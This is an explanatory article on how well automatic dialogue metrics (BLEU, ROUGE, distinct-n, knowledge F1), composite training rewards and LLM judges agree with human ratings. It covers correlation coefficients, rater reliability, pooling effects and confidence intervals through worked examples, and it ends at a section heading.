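# How well automatic dialogue metrics and composite rewards agree with human ratings

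## What the metrics measure and how agreement with people is calculated

An automatic dialogue metric is a program that scores a chatbot's reply, a whole conversation, or the chatbot overall, without a person reading the text. Scoring is fairly easy when the dialogue has an outcome to check, such as whether a booking system reserved a restaurant table. Open-ended conversation, such as a chat about someone's dog, has no such outcome, so only people can tell whether a reply was good. Because human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, researchers use automatic metrics for most of their day-to-day comparisons, hoping that a higher score means a conversation people would like better.

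Most of the common metrics measure one quality, such as the variety of words a chatbot uses. A composite reward combines several measured qualities into one score for training the chatbot. The chatbot holds practice conversations, gets a score for each, and shifts towards the choices that led to higher scores. The designer chooses the qualities and their weights. In *Know More about Each Other*, Bao, He and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu (2019) added a score for coherence to a score for how many background facts two chatbots bring up without repeating themselves. The sum had a correlation of 0.623 with human ratings, compared with 0.441 for knowledge F1, a standard measure of word overlap with the background facts.

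The remaining questions are how closely automatic metrics match human ratings of open-ended conversation, and whether a reward built from several qualities matches them more closely in general, not just in one experiment. Answering either question clearly requires knowing what each metric counts and which two quantities a correlation of 0.623 relates.

### Overlap with a reference reply

Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016), in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, illustrate the difficulty with an exchange in which one speaker asks what the other wants to do tonight, and the other suggests a movie. In the recorded conversation, the first speaker declines: "Nah, I hate that stuff, let's do something active." A chatbot in the first speaker's place answers, "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!" Both replies are sensible, but they share no words, and one declines while the other accepts,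 so a metric that rewards similarity to the recorded reply gives the chatbot a zero.

Dialogue researchers borrowed such overlap metrics from fields where the right answer varies less. BLEU comes from machine translation. It takes the share of a text's single words that also occur in a human reference text, and the same share for sequences of two, three and four words, with a cap so that repeating a matching word earns nothing extra. With p₁ to p₄ for the four shares, the score is

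BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

where BP, the brevity penalty, is 1 unless the text is shorter than the reference. If it is shorter, BP is e^(1 − r/c), with r the length of the reference and c the length of the text. ROUGE is a family of overlap scores from automatic summarisation. The version that Liu and colleagues used, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, gaps allowed. It divides the length of that series by the length of the generated text (precision) and by the length of the reference (recall), and combines the two into one figure.

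In translation, BLEU agreed closely with human judges. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*, had 20 people judge English versions of 50 Chinese sentences by three programs and two human translators. BLEU correlated at 0.99 with the judges who knew only English and at 0.96 with the bilingual ones. A remark in conversation limits what the reply can contain far less than a Chinese sentence limits its translation, and when Liu and colleagues tried the overlap metrics on dialogue, they found weak correlations or none. BLEU also multiplies its four shares together, so a reply with no four-word sequence in common with the reference scores zero however many single words match. Newer versions add a small constant ("smoothing") to avoid this.

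### Word variety and use of background facts

Distinct-n needs no reference reply at all. It grew out of a particular fault in the neural chatbots of the mid-2010s, which answered nearly everything with "I don't know" or something like it. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, counted four stock phrases of this sort that together made up 32% of a model's replies to lines from film scripts. To measure the fault they counted different words and different two-word sequences:

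distinct-1 = number of different words ÷ total number of words

distinct-2 = number of different two-word sequences ÷ total number of words

The division is meant to stop a chatbot from scoring higher merely by writing more, but it adds a length bias of its own. Bao and colleagues also divide both counts by the total number of words. Other papers divide the second count by the total number of two-word sequences, which gives a higher figure for the same text.

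Knowledge F1 applies where the chatbot has some background text to draw on, such as a few sentences about the person it is supposed to be. Write W_G for the set of words in the generated conversation and W_K for the set of words in the background facts, leaving out "stop words" such as "the" and "have" in both cases. Then, in the form that Bao and colleagues use,

knowledge recall = number of words in both sets ÷ number of words in W_K

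knowledge precision = number of words in both sets ÷ number of words in W_G

knowledge F1 = 2 × recall × precision ÷ (recall + precision)

The last line is the harmonic mean, which stays low unless recall and precision are both fairly high.

Suppose a chatbot generates a four-line conversation between two speakers whose background facts are "i have a black cat" and "i play chess on sundays". One speaker asks "do you have a pet" and the other answers "yes i have a black cat". The first then asks "do you have a hobby" and the other answers "yes i play chess". The four lines contain 20 words, 12 of them different. They also contain 16 two-word sequences, 11 of them different, because "have a" appears three times and "do you", "you have" and "yes i" appear twice each. If the stop words are do, you, have, a, yes, i and on, then W_G, from the generated lines, is pet, black, cat, hobby, play and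 chess, and W_K, from the background facts, is black, cat, play, chess and sundays. The two sets share four words.

| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| distinct-1 | 12 ÷ 20 | 0.60 |
| distinct-2, divided by words | 11 ÷ 20 | 0.55 |
| distinct-2, divided by two-word sequences | 11 ÷ 16 | 0.69 |
| knowledge recall | 4 ÷ 5 | 0.80 |
| knowledge precision | 4 ÷ 6 | 0.67 |
| knowledge F1 | 2 × 4 ÷ (5 + 6) | 0.73 |

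"Knowledge F1" refers to two different measures. Bao and colleagues compare the generated text with all the background facts. Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021), in *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*, compare a reply with the single piece of knowledge the human speaker used at that point in the original conversation. This second measure requires a dataset that records which knowledge the speaker used, such as Wizard of Wikipedia, in which one of two people chatting could consult Wikipedia passages.

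A correlation found for one of these measures is not evidence about the other, because they can score the same replies differently. Suppose the chatbot in the conversation above answers the question about hobbies with "i have a black cat". Scored alone against all the background facts, that last line gets 0.57, the same as "yes i play chess", because each reply contains two of the five background words and no other content word. If a human speaker had used the fact about chess here, overlap with that fact, counting all words, would give "yes i play chess" an F1 of 0.67 and "i have a black cat" 0.20. Even a good conversationalist should not be expected to get a perfect score. When Shuster and colleagues scored the human speakers' own replies in this second way, the replies got 35.9 out of 100 on Wizard of Wikipedia and 5.2 on a dataset of conversations about films.

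### How researchers collect human ratings

The simplest method is a numbered scale, often called a Likert scale. Liu and colleagues showed 25 volunteers from a computer science department a short piece of a conversation and one proposed reply, and asked them to rate how appropriate the reply was from 1 to 5. For each dataset, each volunteer rated five replies to each of 20 conversations, or 100 replies in total. The five included one picked at random from elsewhere and one written by a person, so that the replies ranged from bad to good.

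Rating scales have well-known weaknesses. Raters use them differently, so one may give a 4 where another gives a 3. The first system a rater sees affects the scores they give later ones, and the pool of raters changes over time, so last year's scores may not be comparable with today's. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) attributes these problems to people being worse at placing a single thing on an absolute scale than at telling two things apart. *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020) makes the same case for comparison. Its two expert judges looked at 400 pairs of dialogues and chose the dialogue in each pair after which they would be more likely to come back as the user.

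Pairwise choices come in several forms. Li and colleagues had five judges compare two replies to the same message, with ties allowed. *ACUTE-EVAL* (2019) introduced a comparison of two whole conversations, because judges cannot tell from a single reply whether a chatbot repeats itself or contradicts what it wrote earlier. Smith and colleagues tried a live version, in which a crowdworker chats with what looks like one partner but at every turn picks the better of two replies from different models. The conversation then continues from the chosen reply. They compared this with four other methods, including scales and comparisons of finished conversations, and no method was best in every case. Choosing at every turn worked well when the models differed plainly in how well their replies fitted the context. Comparing whole conversations worked well when the differences took several turns to show,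 and scales worked well when two models were much alike apart from a slight difference in quality.

The question raters are asked matters as much as the rating format. Li and colleagues told their judges to prefer the reply that was more specific to the message, and they had designed their new system to produce specific replies. It beat the standard system by 0.11 on average (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.14). On other days, seven judges rated the new system's replies for overall quality on a 5-point scale, without comparing them to another system's, and the mean was 3.84. Only the comparison bears on whether the new system is better than the standard one, and it leaves open whether either is good.

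Some studies ask raters for one overall verdict, and others ask about separate qualities. Bao and colleagues had three crowdworkers compare each pair of conversations overall and separately for the amount of knowledge expressed, freedom from repetition, and coherence. Shuster and colleagues asked members of their laboratory whether a reply was consistent, engaging and knowledgeable, and whether any of it was false. Raters found 85.5% of a plain language model's replies engaging and 34.1% knowledgeable, compared with 71.2% and 94.9% for a version that looked things up in Wikipedia first. A metric that agrees with raters about which of these systems is more engaging must therefore disagree with them about which is more knowledgeable. "Agreement with human ratings" means little unless the reader knows which rating the metric was tested against.

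Raters also disagree with each other, and there are two usual ways of measuring by how much. Cohen's kappa compares two raters item by item. In its basic form it is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of items on which the two gave the same score and pₑ the share on which they would do so by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The median kappa among Liu and colleagues' volunteers was about 0.55, and they dropped two people who fell below 0.2. The other way is to split the raters at random into two groups and correlate the groups' scores, and by this measure the same volunteers reached about 0.95. There is no contradiction: individual quirks largely cancel out in the score of a dozen people. Reliability of this kind also limits what a metric can achieve. If two groups of raters correlate at only 0.5 and their errors are independent,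 then even a metric that captured the true quality perfectly would correlate with either group at no more than about 0.71, the square root of 0.5.

### Three correlation coefficients

Once each item has a metric score x and a human rating y, researchers calculate a correlation coefficient. Three are in common use. All run from −1 to +1, and none is affected by a difference in scale, such as a metric that runs from 0 to 1 and ratings that run from 1 to 5.

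Pearson's r measures how close the points lie to a straight line. With x̄ and ȳ for the two averages,

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) ÷ √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

Its square is the share of the variation in the ratings that a straight-line prediction from the metric accounts for, so an r of 0.5 leaves three quarters of the variation unexplained. Spearman's ρ is Pearson's r worked out on ranks (lowest, second lowest and so on) instead of on the scores themselves. Where no two scores are equal it comes to

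ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

with d the difference between an item's two ranks and n the number of items. Kendall's τ looks at every possible pair of items and asks whether metric and people put the pair in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) ÷ (number of pairs)

Take five replies, scored as follows.

| Reply | Human rating | Metric score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.1 |
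| B | 2 | 0.3 |
| C | 3 | 0.2 |
| D | 4 | 0.4 |
| E | 5 | 1.0 |

The metric ranks B and C in the wrong order and gives E a very high score. Pearson's r is 0.85, Spearman's ρ is 0.90, and Kendall's τ is 0.80, because nine of the ten pairs are in the right order and one is not. If E's score drops from 1.0 to 0.5, the order stays the same, so ρ and τ do not change, but r rises to 0.90 because the points lie closer to a line. Differences of 0.05 or 0.10 between papers can therefore come entirely from which coefficient they report or how the metric spaces its scores.

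The best coefficient depends on the use. If a metric only has to rank systems, a curved relationship with human ratings does no harm, and a rank coefficient does not penalise it. But as *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (2020) points out, many systems are nearly equal in quality, and rank coefficients heavily penalise a metric for swapping two that hardly differ. For that reason, the yearly contest for translation metrics switched to Pearson for ranking systems in 2014. Ratings from 1 to 5 also produce many ties, which a variant of Kendall's τ called τ-b allows for by adjusting the denominator.

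These formulas require scores, so they cannot be applied directly to pairwise choices. *CausalScore* (2024) describes two solutions, applied to 1,800 choices by 16 annotators. The first converts the choices into whole-number scores for each reply. The second keeps each choice as a two-valued variable and correlates it with the difference between the metric's scores for the two replies. This correlation is the point-biserial coefficient, which is Pearson's r when one variable has only two values.

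### Response, conversation and system level

In the example above, each data point was one reply, so agreement was calculated at the response level, which many papers call the turn level. *Simple LLM Prompting is State-of-the-Art for Robust and Multilingual Dialogue Evaluation* (2023) defines the metric at this level as a function f(c, r) that scores a reply, r, given the conversation so far, c. At the conversation level, each point is a whole dialogue. At the system level, each point is one chatbot, with its metric scores and its human ratings each averaged over everything it produced.

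Even when people do the rating, their scores for single replies only partly match their scores for whole dialogues. In *What is wrong with you?* (2022), crowdworkers marked single replies 0, 1 or 2 in dialogues that other crowdworkers had already rated as a whole. The average mark of a dialogue's replies correlated with its overall rating at 0.45 (Pearson) and 0.48 (Spearman). Some of the mismatch must come from disagreement between raters, since different people gave the two sets of ratings. But a conversation can also go wrong in ways that no single reply shows, and psychologists have found that people give extra weight to the beginning and end of what they judge.

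The choice of level can turn a result upside down. Here are invented scores for three systems that each answer the same two messages.

| System | Human ratings | Human average | Metric scores | Metric average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3 | 2 | 3, 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2, 4 | 3 | 4, 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3, 5 | 4 | 5, 3 | 4 |

When three systems each answer the same two messages, the correlation between metric scores and human ratings can depend on how the six replies are grouped. In this example, it is +1 at the system level, but Pearson's r is −0.2 when all six replies are pooled (global level). The correlation is −1 within each system (item level), because the metric gives the worse of each system's two replies the higher score, and +1 when the three systems' answers to each message are compared (input level). *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues,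 2024) uses these names for the four groupings. The global, item and input levels all use single replies, so "response level" in a paper may mean any of them, and some papers do not make clear which.

Gao and colleagues combined the four groupings with the three coefficients and ranked 32 metrics by each of the twelve methods. On a widely used set of rated summaries, no two methods gave the same ranking, and changing the grouping altered the ranking more than changing the coefficient did. They then split the data randomly in half a thousand times and checked how closely the rankings from the two halves matched. Across 30 sets of ratings, some of them for dialogue, pooling all replies and using Pearson gave the most stable rankings, and the system level gave the least stable. This stability is a reason to trust pooled figures as measurements, but it does not make them the right figures for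 someone who only wants to know which of two chatbots is better.

Averages help with ranking systems because a metric that is erratic on single replies can still rank systems well once its errors cancel out. *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics* (2021) found several such metrics. But averaging leaves few points to correlate. One dialogue dataset in Gao and colleagues' collection has five systems answering 60 inputs, which gives 300 points when the replies are pooled and only five at the system level. Some datasets have only two systems, and a line through two points always fits, so the correlation is +1 or −1 however good or bad the metric is. BLEU's high correlations in translation were also at the system level. Papineni and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.9958 with fluency ratings for French, but this came from six systems, one of which was a human translator,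 and a single point far from the rest can raise Pearson's r almost by itself. Having fewer points also raises the correlation needed for statistical significance at the usual 5% level, from about 0.20 with 100 replies to about 0.88 with five systems.

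## What the formulas imply before any data are collected

Some weaknesses of these metrics, and of using correlation to test them, follow from arithmetic alone. Knowing these weaknesses helps readers judge whether a high or low correlation comes from the metric or from how researchers set up the test.

### Distinct-n falls as the text gets longer

Suppose a chatbot picks every word at random from a vocabulary of V words, all equally likely. The chance that one pick misses a particular word is (V − 1)/V, so the chance that C picks in a row all miss it is ((V − 1)/V)^C. Each word therefore turns up at least once with probability 1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C, and adding this up over the vocabulary gives

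average number of different words = V × [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C]

Dividing by C gives the average distinct-1. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, it is about 0.95 for a text of 100 words, 0.63 for 1,000 words and 0.20 for 5,000. The score falls even though the chatbot remains equally varied throughout, because after 5,000 picks it has used about 993 of its 1,000 words and nearly every word it adds is a repeat.

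Distinct-1 penalises chatbots that write longer replies. If two chatbots draw on the same 1,000 words and answer 100 messages each, one in 5 words and the other in 10, their scores will be about 0.79 and 0.63. The same chatbot will also score lower on a large set of test messages than on a small one, so scores from papers with different test sets are not comparable. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022) point out in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* that a developer can raise the score just by changing a setting that shortens the replies. They also found that the score fell as sentences got longer in film subtitles, using 2,000 sentences of each length. Psychologists who had earlier used the same ratio to study children's speech noticed that it fell as a child went on talking.

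Their remedy is to divide by the number of different words that the random chatbot would produce, instead of by the total. With N for the number of different words actually found,

expectation-adjusted distinct = N ÷ (V × [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C])

For the random chatbot this comes to 1 on average at any length. Real chatbots use some words far more than others, and the formula does not account for this. A crude stand-in for a real chatbot is one that uses only 500 of the 1,000 words and picks evenly among those.

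| Words generated | distinct-1, using 1,000 words | Adjusted | distinct-1, using 500 words | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| 5,000 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The adjusted score falls much less than the original, but it still drops by almost half for the chatbot with the smaller vocabulary. Some length bias therefore remains for every real chatbot, because none uses the whole vocabulary evenly. Liu, Sabour and colleagues assume that length affects ordinary text in rough proportion to its effect on the random ideal. This assumption held well enough for film subtitles and Reddit posts but failed on Twitter, where longer messages still got lower adjusted scores, probably because the length limit makes people pack more into few words. The researchers advise checking the adjusted score against length on the training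 data before using it.

The user must also choose V. The suggested value is 30,522, the vocabulary size of the language model BERT. With a V that large, the adjustment matters when researchers pool thousands of replies but barely changes the score of a single conversation. The random chatbot would produce about 984 different words in a text of 1,000, and dividing by 984 instead of 1,000 makes little difference. The score can also exceed 1: a text of 100 words, all different, gets 1.05 if V is 1,000. In a comparison of ten systems, whose raters were told to allow for length, the adjusted version agreed with ratings of diversity somewhat better than the original. Neither version accounts for meaning, so a string of words picked at random from a dictionary would score close to the maximum.

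### Knowledge F1 rewards some bad replies

If s is the number of words that the generated text shares with the background facts, the formula for knowledge F1 reduces to

knowledge F1 = 2s ÷ (number of words in W_K + number of words in W_G)

The formula's only inputs are two sets of words. In the earlier example, the background facts had five content words: black, cat, play, chess and sundays. The table shows scores for other possible chatbot replies, with "not", "and" and similar small words added to the list of stop words.

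| Generated text | Shared words | Words in W_G | Knowledge F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| i have a black cat. i play chess on sundays | 5 | 5 | 1.00 |
| the same two sentences, ten times over | 5 | 5 | 1.00 |
| i play a black cat. i have chess on sundays | 5 | 5 | 1.00 |
| i do not have a black cat and i do not play chess on sundays | 5 | 5 | 1.00 |
| my pet is a dark kitten and i like board games at the weekend | 0 | 7 | 0.00 |
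| hello, nice to meet you, how was your weekend? i have a black cat. i play chess on sundays | 5 | 9 | 0.71 |

Repeating the facts ten times does not lower the score, because a set contains each word only once. The score also stays at its maximum if the chatbot swaps the verbs, which turns the facts into nonsense, or denies both facts. A chatbot that mentions its dark kitten and its board games stays close to the background but scores zero because it uses different words. Even "cats" does not match "cat" unless the program first strips the endings. A version that counted every occurrence of a word would penalise the repetition, but not the nonsense or the denial.

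The friendly greeting in the last row lowers the score by almost 0.3. Each new content word from outside the background adds one to the size of W_G and nothing to s, so precision drops from 1 to 5/9. A chatbot that asks about its partner's weekend therefore scores below one that only recites its facts, though most people would probably rather talk to the first. Repeating the greeting later doesn't lower the score further, because only new words add to W_G.

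The metric could still correlate highly with human ratings. If the chatbots in a study seldom write nonsense or contradict their background, the number of background words they use may be a fairly good guide to how informative they are. But the correlation would then depend on those chatbots as much as on the metric, and it might not hold for chatbots with different faults.

### When adding scores together helps

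A composite reward combines measures to compensate for what each one misses. How much this can improve agreement with human ratings depends on how closely each component correlates with those ratings and with the other components.

Suppose there are k components, each standardised, which means subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation so that all have the same spread. Component i correlates with the ratings at ρᵢ, and any two components correlate with each other at r. The covariance of the sum with the standardised ratings is then just the total of the ρᵢ. The variance of a sum, as Individual Psychometrics' *Composite Scores* explains, is the total of all the entries in the components' covariance table. Here that table has k ones on the diagonal and k(k − 1) entries of r elsewhere. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviation of the sum gives

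correlation of the sum with the ratings = Σρᵢ ÷ √(k + k(k − 1)r)

The table shows what happens to a component that correlates with the ratings at 0.45 when a designer adds another to it.

| Added component's correlation with ratings | Correlation between the components | Correlation of the sum with ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.52 |
| 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.46 |
| 0.15 | 0 | 0.42 |
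| 0 | 0 | 0.32 |

Combining two equally good components improves agreement with human ratings a lot if they are unrelated and almost not at all if they measure nearly the same thing. By the same formula, two unrelated components that each did as well as knowledge F1 in Bao and colleagues' experiment (0.441) would together reach 0.62, the same as their composite reward. A gain of that size is therefore unsurprising, but it requires components that overlap very little, or at least one component that beats knowledge F1 by itself.

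The table also shows that adding a component can lower the composite's correlation with the ratings even if the component itself correlates positively with them. Adding one that correlates at 0.15, for example, lowers the correlation from 0.45 to 0.42. For two components, the equal-weight sum beats the better one only if the weaker one's correlation with the ratings is more than √(2 + 2r) − 1 times the better one's. That threshold is 41% if the two components are uncorrelated and 73% if they correlate at 0.5. Psychologists know the same problem from hiring, where employers add up the results of several tests. In *Effects of predictor weighting methods on incremental validity*, Sackett, Dahlke and colleagues (2017) showed that two equally weighted tests can predict job performance less well than the first test alone. *Understanding how and why adding valid predictors can decrease the validity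 of selection composites* (2019) attributes this to the trade-off in the formula between how well a new test predicts performance and how much it overlaps with the others.

Adding more components of the same kind soon helps very little. If ten components each correlate with the ratings at 0.45 and with each other at 0.5, their composite correlates with the ratings at 0.61. Adding more such components cannot raise that correlation above 0.64.

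Designers often add up the raw scores without standardising them. Individual Psychometrics warns that this weights each component by its standard deviation, regardless of the weights the designer intended. Suppose one component correlates with the ratings at 0.2 and another, unrelated to it, at 0.5. The sum of their standardised scores correlates with the ratings at 0.49. If the weaker component has ten times the standard deviation of the stronger one, the correlation for the raw sum is only 0.25, because the stronger component hardly affects the total.

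Fitting the weights to human ratings by regression avoids most of this, since a useless component gets a weight near zero. But the fit also picks up chance patterns in those ratings, so the weights have to be tested on ratings that were not used in the fit. They may also not work for another kind of conversation. Mehri, Choi and colleagues (2022) argue in *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* that overall quality combines several qualities, whose relative importance depends on the setting. For example, a program that books restaurants has to be accurate but need not be engaging. They propose measuring each quality separately and letting users set the weights for their own application.

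### Noise in the ratings lowers every correlation

Reliability, in the definition Individual Psychometrics uses, is the share of the variation in a set of scores that comes from true differences and not from error. Random error in human ratings does not change their covariance with a metric on average. It does widen their spread, which is part of the denominator of Pearson's r, and so

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the metric × reliability of the ratings)

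According to the attenuation formula, the observed correlation between a metric and human ratings equals their true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. A program that always gives the same text the same score has a reliability of 1, so only unreliability in the ratings lowers the observed correlation.

If a single rater's scores have a reliability of 0.3, the average of m raters' scores has a reliability of 0.3m ÷ (1 + 0.3(m − 1)), which is 0.56 for three raters and 0.81 for ten. A metric that would correlate at 0.80 with the average rating from an unlimited number of raters would then have an observed correlation of 0.44 with one rater, 0.60 with three and 0.72 with ten. Two papers could therefore report 0.44 and 0.72 for the same metric on the same replies only because the first used one rater and the second used ten.

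Noise also distorts a common comparison, which treats a metric as good enough to replace human raters if it agrees with them as well as they agree with each other. If ratings have a reliability of 0.5, two raters will correlate at 0.5, because both sets of scores contain error. The metric above contains no random error and will correlate with either rater at 0.57. It appears better than a human rater, although it accounts for only 64% of the true variation in quality.

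*Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) found this pattern in real data. It used about 10,000 pairs of sentences, and five people had judged whether one sentence in each pair followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Agreement was measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which allows for chance much as Cohen's kappa does. Alpha was 0.72 between the language model Claude 3 Sonnet and the human majority, and 0.70 among the people themselves. On the 58% of pairs where all five people gave the same answer, it was 0.83 for the model and 1.00 for the people. On the pairs where people disagreed most, it was 0.37 for the model and 0.04 for the people. The human figures partly reflect the sorting, since pairs chosen for unanimity are bound to show perfect agreement. The model's 0.83 is more informative because it shows that the model made mistakes on pairs where all five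 people agreed, and these mistakes are not visible in the overall figure.

The attenuation formula assumes that the raters' errors are uncorrelated with the metric's scores. If hurried raters and the metric both tend to give long replies higher scores, this shared bias raises the correlation without making the metric a better measure of quality.

### Pooling can create a correlation

Suppose people rate four replies from one chatbot 1, 2, 1 and 2, and a metric scores them 1, 1, 2 and 2. For a better chatbot, the ratings are 4, 5, 4 and 5, and the metric scores are 4, 4, 5 and 5. The correlation within each chatbot is zero, but Pearson's r for all eight replies together is 0.90, entirely because of the gap between the chatbots. Even if the gap is only two within-chatbot standard deviations on both the ratings and the metric, pooling equal numbers of replies from the two chatbots gives an r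 of 0.5 when the metric is uncorrelated with the ratings within each chatbot.

This metric ranks the two chatbots correctly, but it would fail as a reward. Training compares conversations by the same chatbot, and within those the metric's scores are unrelated to quality.

Differences between inputs can have the same effect as differences between systems. The 2024 round of the yearly contest for translation metrics included two dummy metrics that ignored the translation being scored. One used only the original sentence and the other only a human reference translation. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (DiIanni and Deutsch, 2025) reports that on English-to-German data these dummies had pooled correlations of 0.262 and 0.246 with human scores, well above BLEU's 0.149. Some sentences are harder to translate than others, so estimating difficulty is enough to predict part of the human scores. Among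 translations of the same sentence, the dummies' correlation with human scores was zero.

They solve this by taking two systems' translations of the same sentence, subtracting one human score from the other, doing the same with the metric scores, and correlating the differences across all sentences. The correlation is then zero for the dummies, 0.151 for BLEU and 0.443 for the best metric. The same method would work for chatbots that answer the same messages. The dummies are also a reason for caution about Gao and colleagues' finding that pooled Pearson correlations rank metrics most stably, because a dummy that predicts difficulty could do equally well on both halves of a dataset.

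A metric can also have a high pooled correlation with human scores and still rank systems wrongly. *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics* (von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak, 2024) examined XCOMET, the best metric in the 2023 contest, on translations from Chinese to English. Its correlation with human scores for single passages was 0.65. But an XCOMET score of 0.7 corresponded to an average human score of −5.2 for the best of the 15 systems and −10.2 for the worst, on a scale where errors count as minus points. XCOMET overrated the worst system enough to rank it 12th instead of 15th. Correlation measures whether higher metric scores go with higher human scores overall, not whether a given metric score corresponds to the same human score for every system.

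### How precisely a study measures a correlation

A correlation from a sample is an estimate, and with few data points it can be far off. The usual way to show this is an interval based on a transformation by the statistician Ronald Fisher. Convert r to

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r))

then add and subtract 1.96 ÷ √(n − 3), where n is the number of data points, and convert both ends back with r = (e^(2z) − 1) ÷ (e^(2z) + 1). The result is an approximate 95% confidence interval.

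| Data points | Interval if r = 0.45 | Interval if r = 0.62 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.25 to 0.84 | −0.02 to 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.28 to 0.59 | 0.48 to 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 0.40 to 0.50 | 0.58 to 0.66 |

With ten systems, a correlation of 0.62 is compatible with no relationship. The formula also assumes the data points are independent. A thousand replies from five chatbots, or from fifty long conversations, contain less information than a thousand unrelated replies, so the true uncertainty is wider than the table shows.

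The two intervals overlap at 100 data points, but this does not settle whether one metric is better. When researchers test two metrics against the same ratings, the errors in the two correlations are related, and the comparison must take this into account. Graham and Baldwin recommended the Williams test for this purpose in 2014, according to *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025). The test uses the correlation between the two metrics as well as their correlations with the ratings. With 100 replies and correlations of 0.62 and 0.45, it gives t = 1.6 if the metrics are uncorrelated with each other, which is below the 1.98 required for significance at the 5% level. If the metrics correlate at 0.5, t is 2.1 and the difference is significant. Readers therefore need to know the correlation between the metrics to check a paper's claim that one is better.

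### Is correlation with people the right test?

Mehri and colleagues argue that correlation with human ratings is not enough to validate a metric. They write that human ratings are often unreliable, come from studies with too few data points, and rest on vague ideas of what the raters should judge. Raters may disagree because they were poorly trained, because the question was ambiguous, or because they like different things, and averaging treats all of this as noise. A low correlation is also hard to interpret. The metric may be bad, or it may measure a quality the raters were not asked about, and we can't tell which from the correlation alone.

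They acknowledged that nobody had yet shown that correlation misleads researchers about which metric is better, and they kept stronger correlation with human ratings as a goal. They also suggested testing whether a metric ranks several replies to the same message as people do, building metrics for individual users' preferences, and measuring what a conversation achieves. For a tutoring program, that could be how much better students do on a later test.

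Later work supplied some of the missing evidence. The dummy metrics that beat BLEU show that a correlation can rank metrics wrongly, although the cause was pooling, not the unreliable raters that concerned the workshop. Elangovan and colleagues' results are more relevant to that concern.

Correlation also misses differences in strictness. If a metric gave every response one point less, its correlation with human ratings would not change. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 language models as judges on 1,994 answers to factual questions. Three experts had also marked each answer against a correct one. Of the 54 models, 36 reached a correlation of at least 0.80 with the experts' average. Of those, only 27 also agreed with individual experts on the marks themselves, by Cohen's kappa, at least about as closely as the experts agreed with each other. That number depends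 a good deal on the cutoff for kappa, since 33 models pass with a looser one.

A metric's strictness does not affect a ranking if it is the same for every system, but XCOMET was stricter with some systems than with others. Strictness matters a great deal if there is a pass mark. *BenGER* (2026), a test of language models on German legal reasoning, therefore reports the average size of the gap between the judge's marks and the human ones, and a separate kappa for pass or fail, as well as two correlation coefficients. It also reports how reliable the human graders are, as the upper limit on any agreement with them.

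The complaint that a single number explains nothing applies whichever coefficient is used. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026), Pearson's r, Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha showed much the same pattern across seven language models, and none helped much to explain why a model and the human raters disagreed. Many researchers do not measure agreement at all. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (2026) found 433 papers on text generation that used both language-model judges and human raters, but only 254 of them compared the two. Most of the other 179 could have done so, because they had used both to measure at least one of the same qualities.

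Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, change the question from whether a metric can replace people to how many human ratings it can save. Suppose two systems have answered a large set of inputs, and people have rated a small part of it. The estimate of the true difference between the systems is

human difference on the rated part + λ × (metric difference on the unrated part − metric difference on the rated part)

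Each "difference" is one system's average score minus the other's, and λ sets how much influence the metric has. If the inputs that people rated happened to favour one system, as measured by the metric, the bracket corrects for it. Any constant bias of the metric towards one system appears in both terms of the bracket and cancels out. For a fixed λ, the estimate is therefore right on average even if the metric is poor.

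A better metric reduces the number of human ratings needed for the same precision. With the best λ and many more unrated inputs than rated ones, the share of ratings saved is roughly the square of the correlation between human and metric score differences on the same input. A correlation of 0.45 saves about 20% of the ratings, and one of 0.62 saves about 38%. Pooled correlations from other papers cannot be used in this formula because they are not correlations between differences on the same input. A metric with a negative correlation also saves some ratings, because λ can be negative.

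When they used the metric alone on their translation data, the 95% confidence intervals from one language-model judge's scores were very narrow but contained the true difference between two systems only about 30% of the time. Scoring more text would have narrowed these intervals further without removing the bias. The combined method's intervals contained the true difference close to 95% of the time and were narrower than those from human ratings alone. The method is less dependable when people have rated only a few inputs, because λ must then be estimated from the same data, and the standard significance test can report too many false differences.

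## Studies that compare scores for single responses

The most common test of a dialogue metric uses a fixed set of replies. Researchers take short pieces of conversation from an existing dataset, have one or more chatbots write the next line, and ask people to rate each reply without talking to the chatbots. They then score the same replies with the metric and correlate the two sets of scores. Once the ratings exist, anyone can try a new metric on them with almost no extra work, so many papers use the same few sets of rated replies.

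### Overlap with the recorded reply
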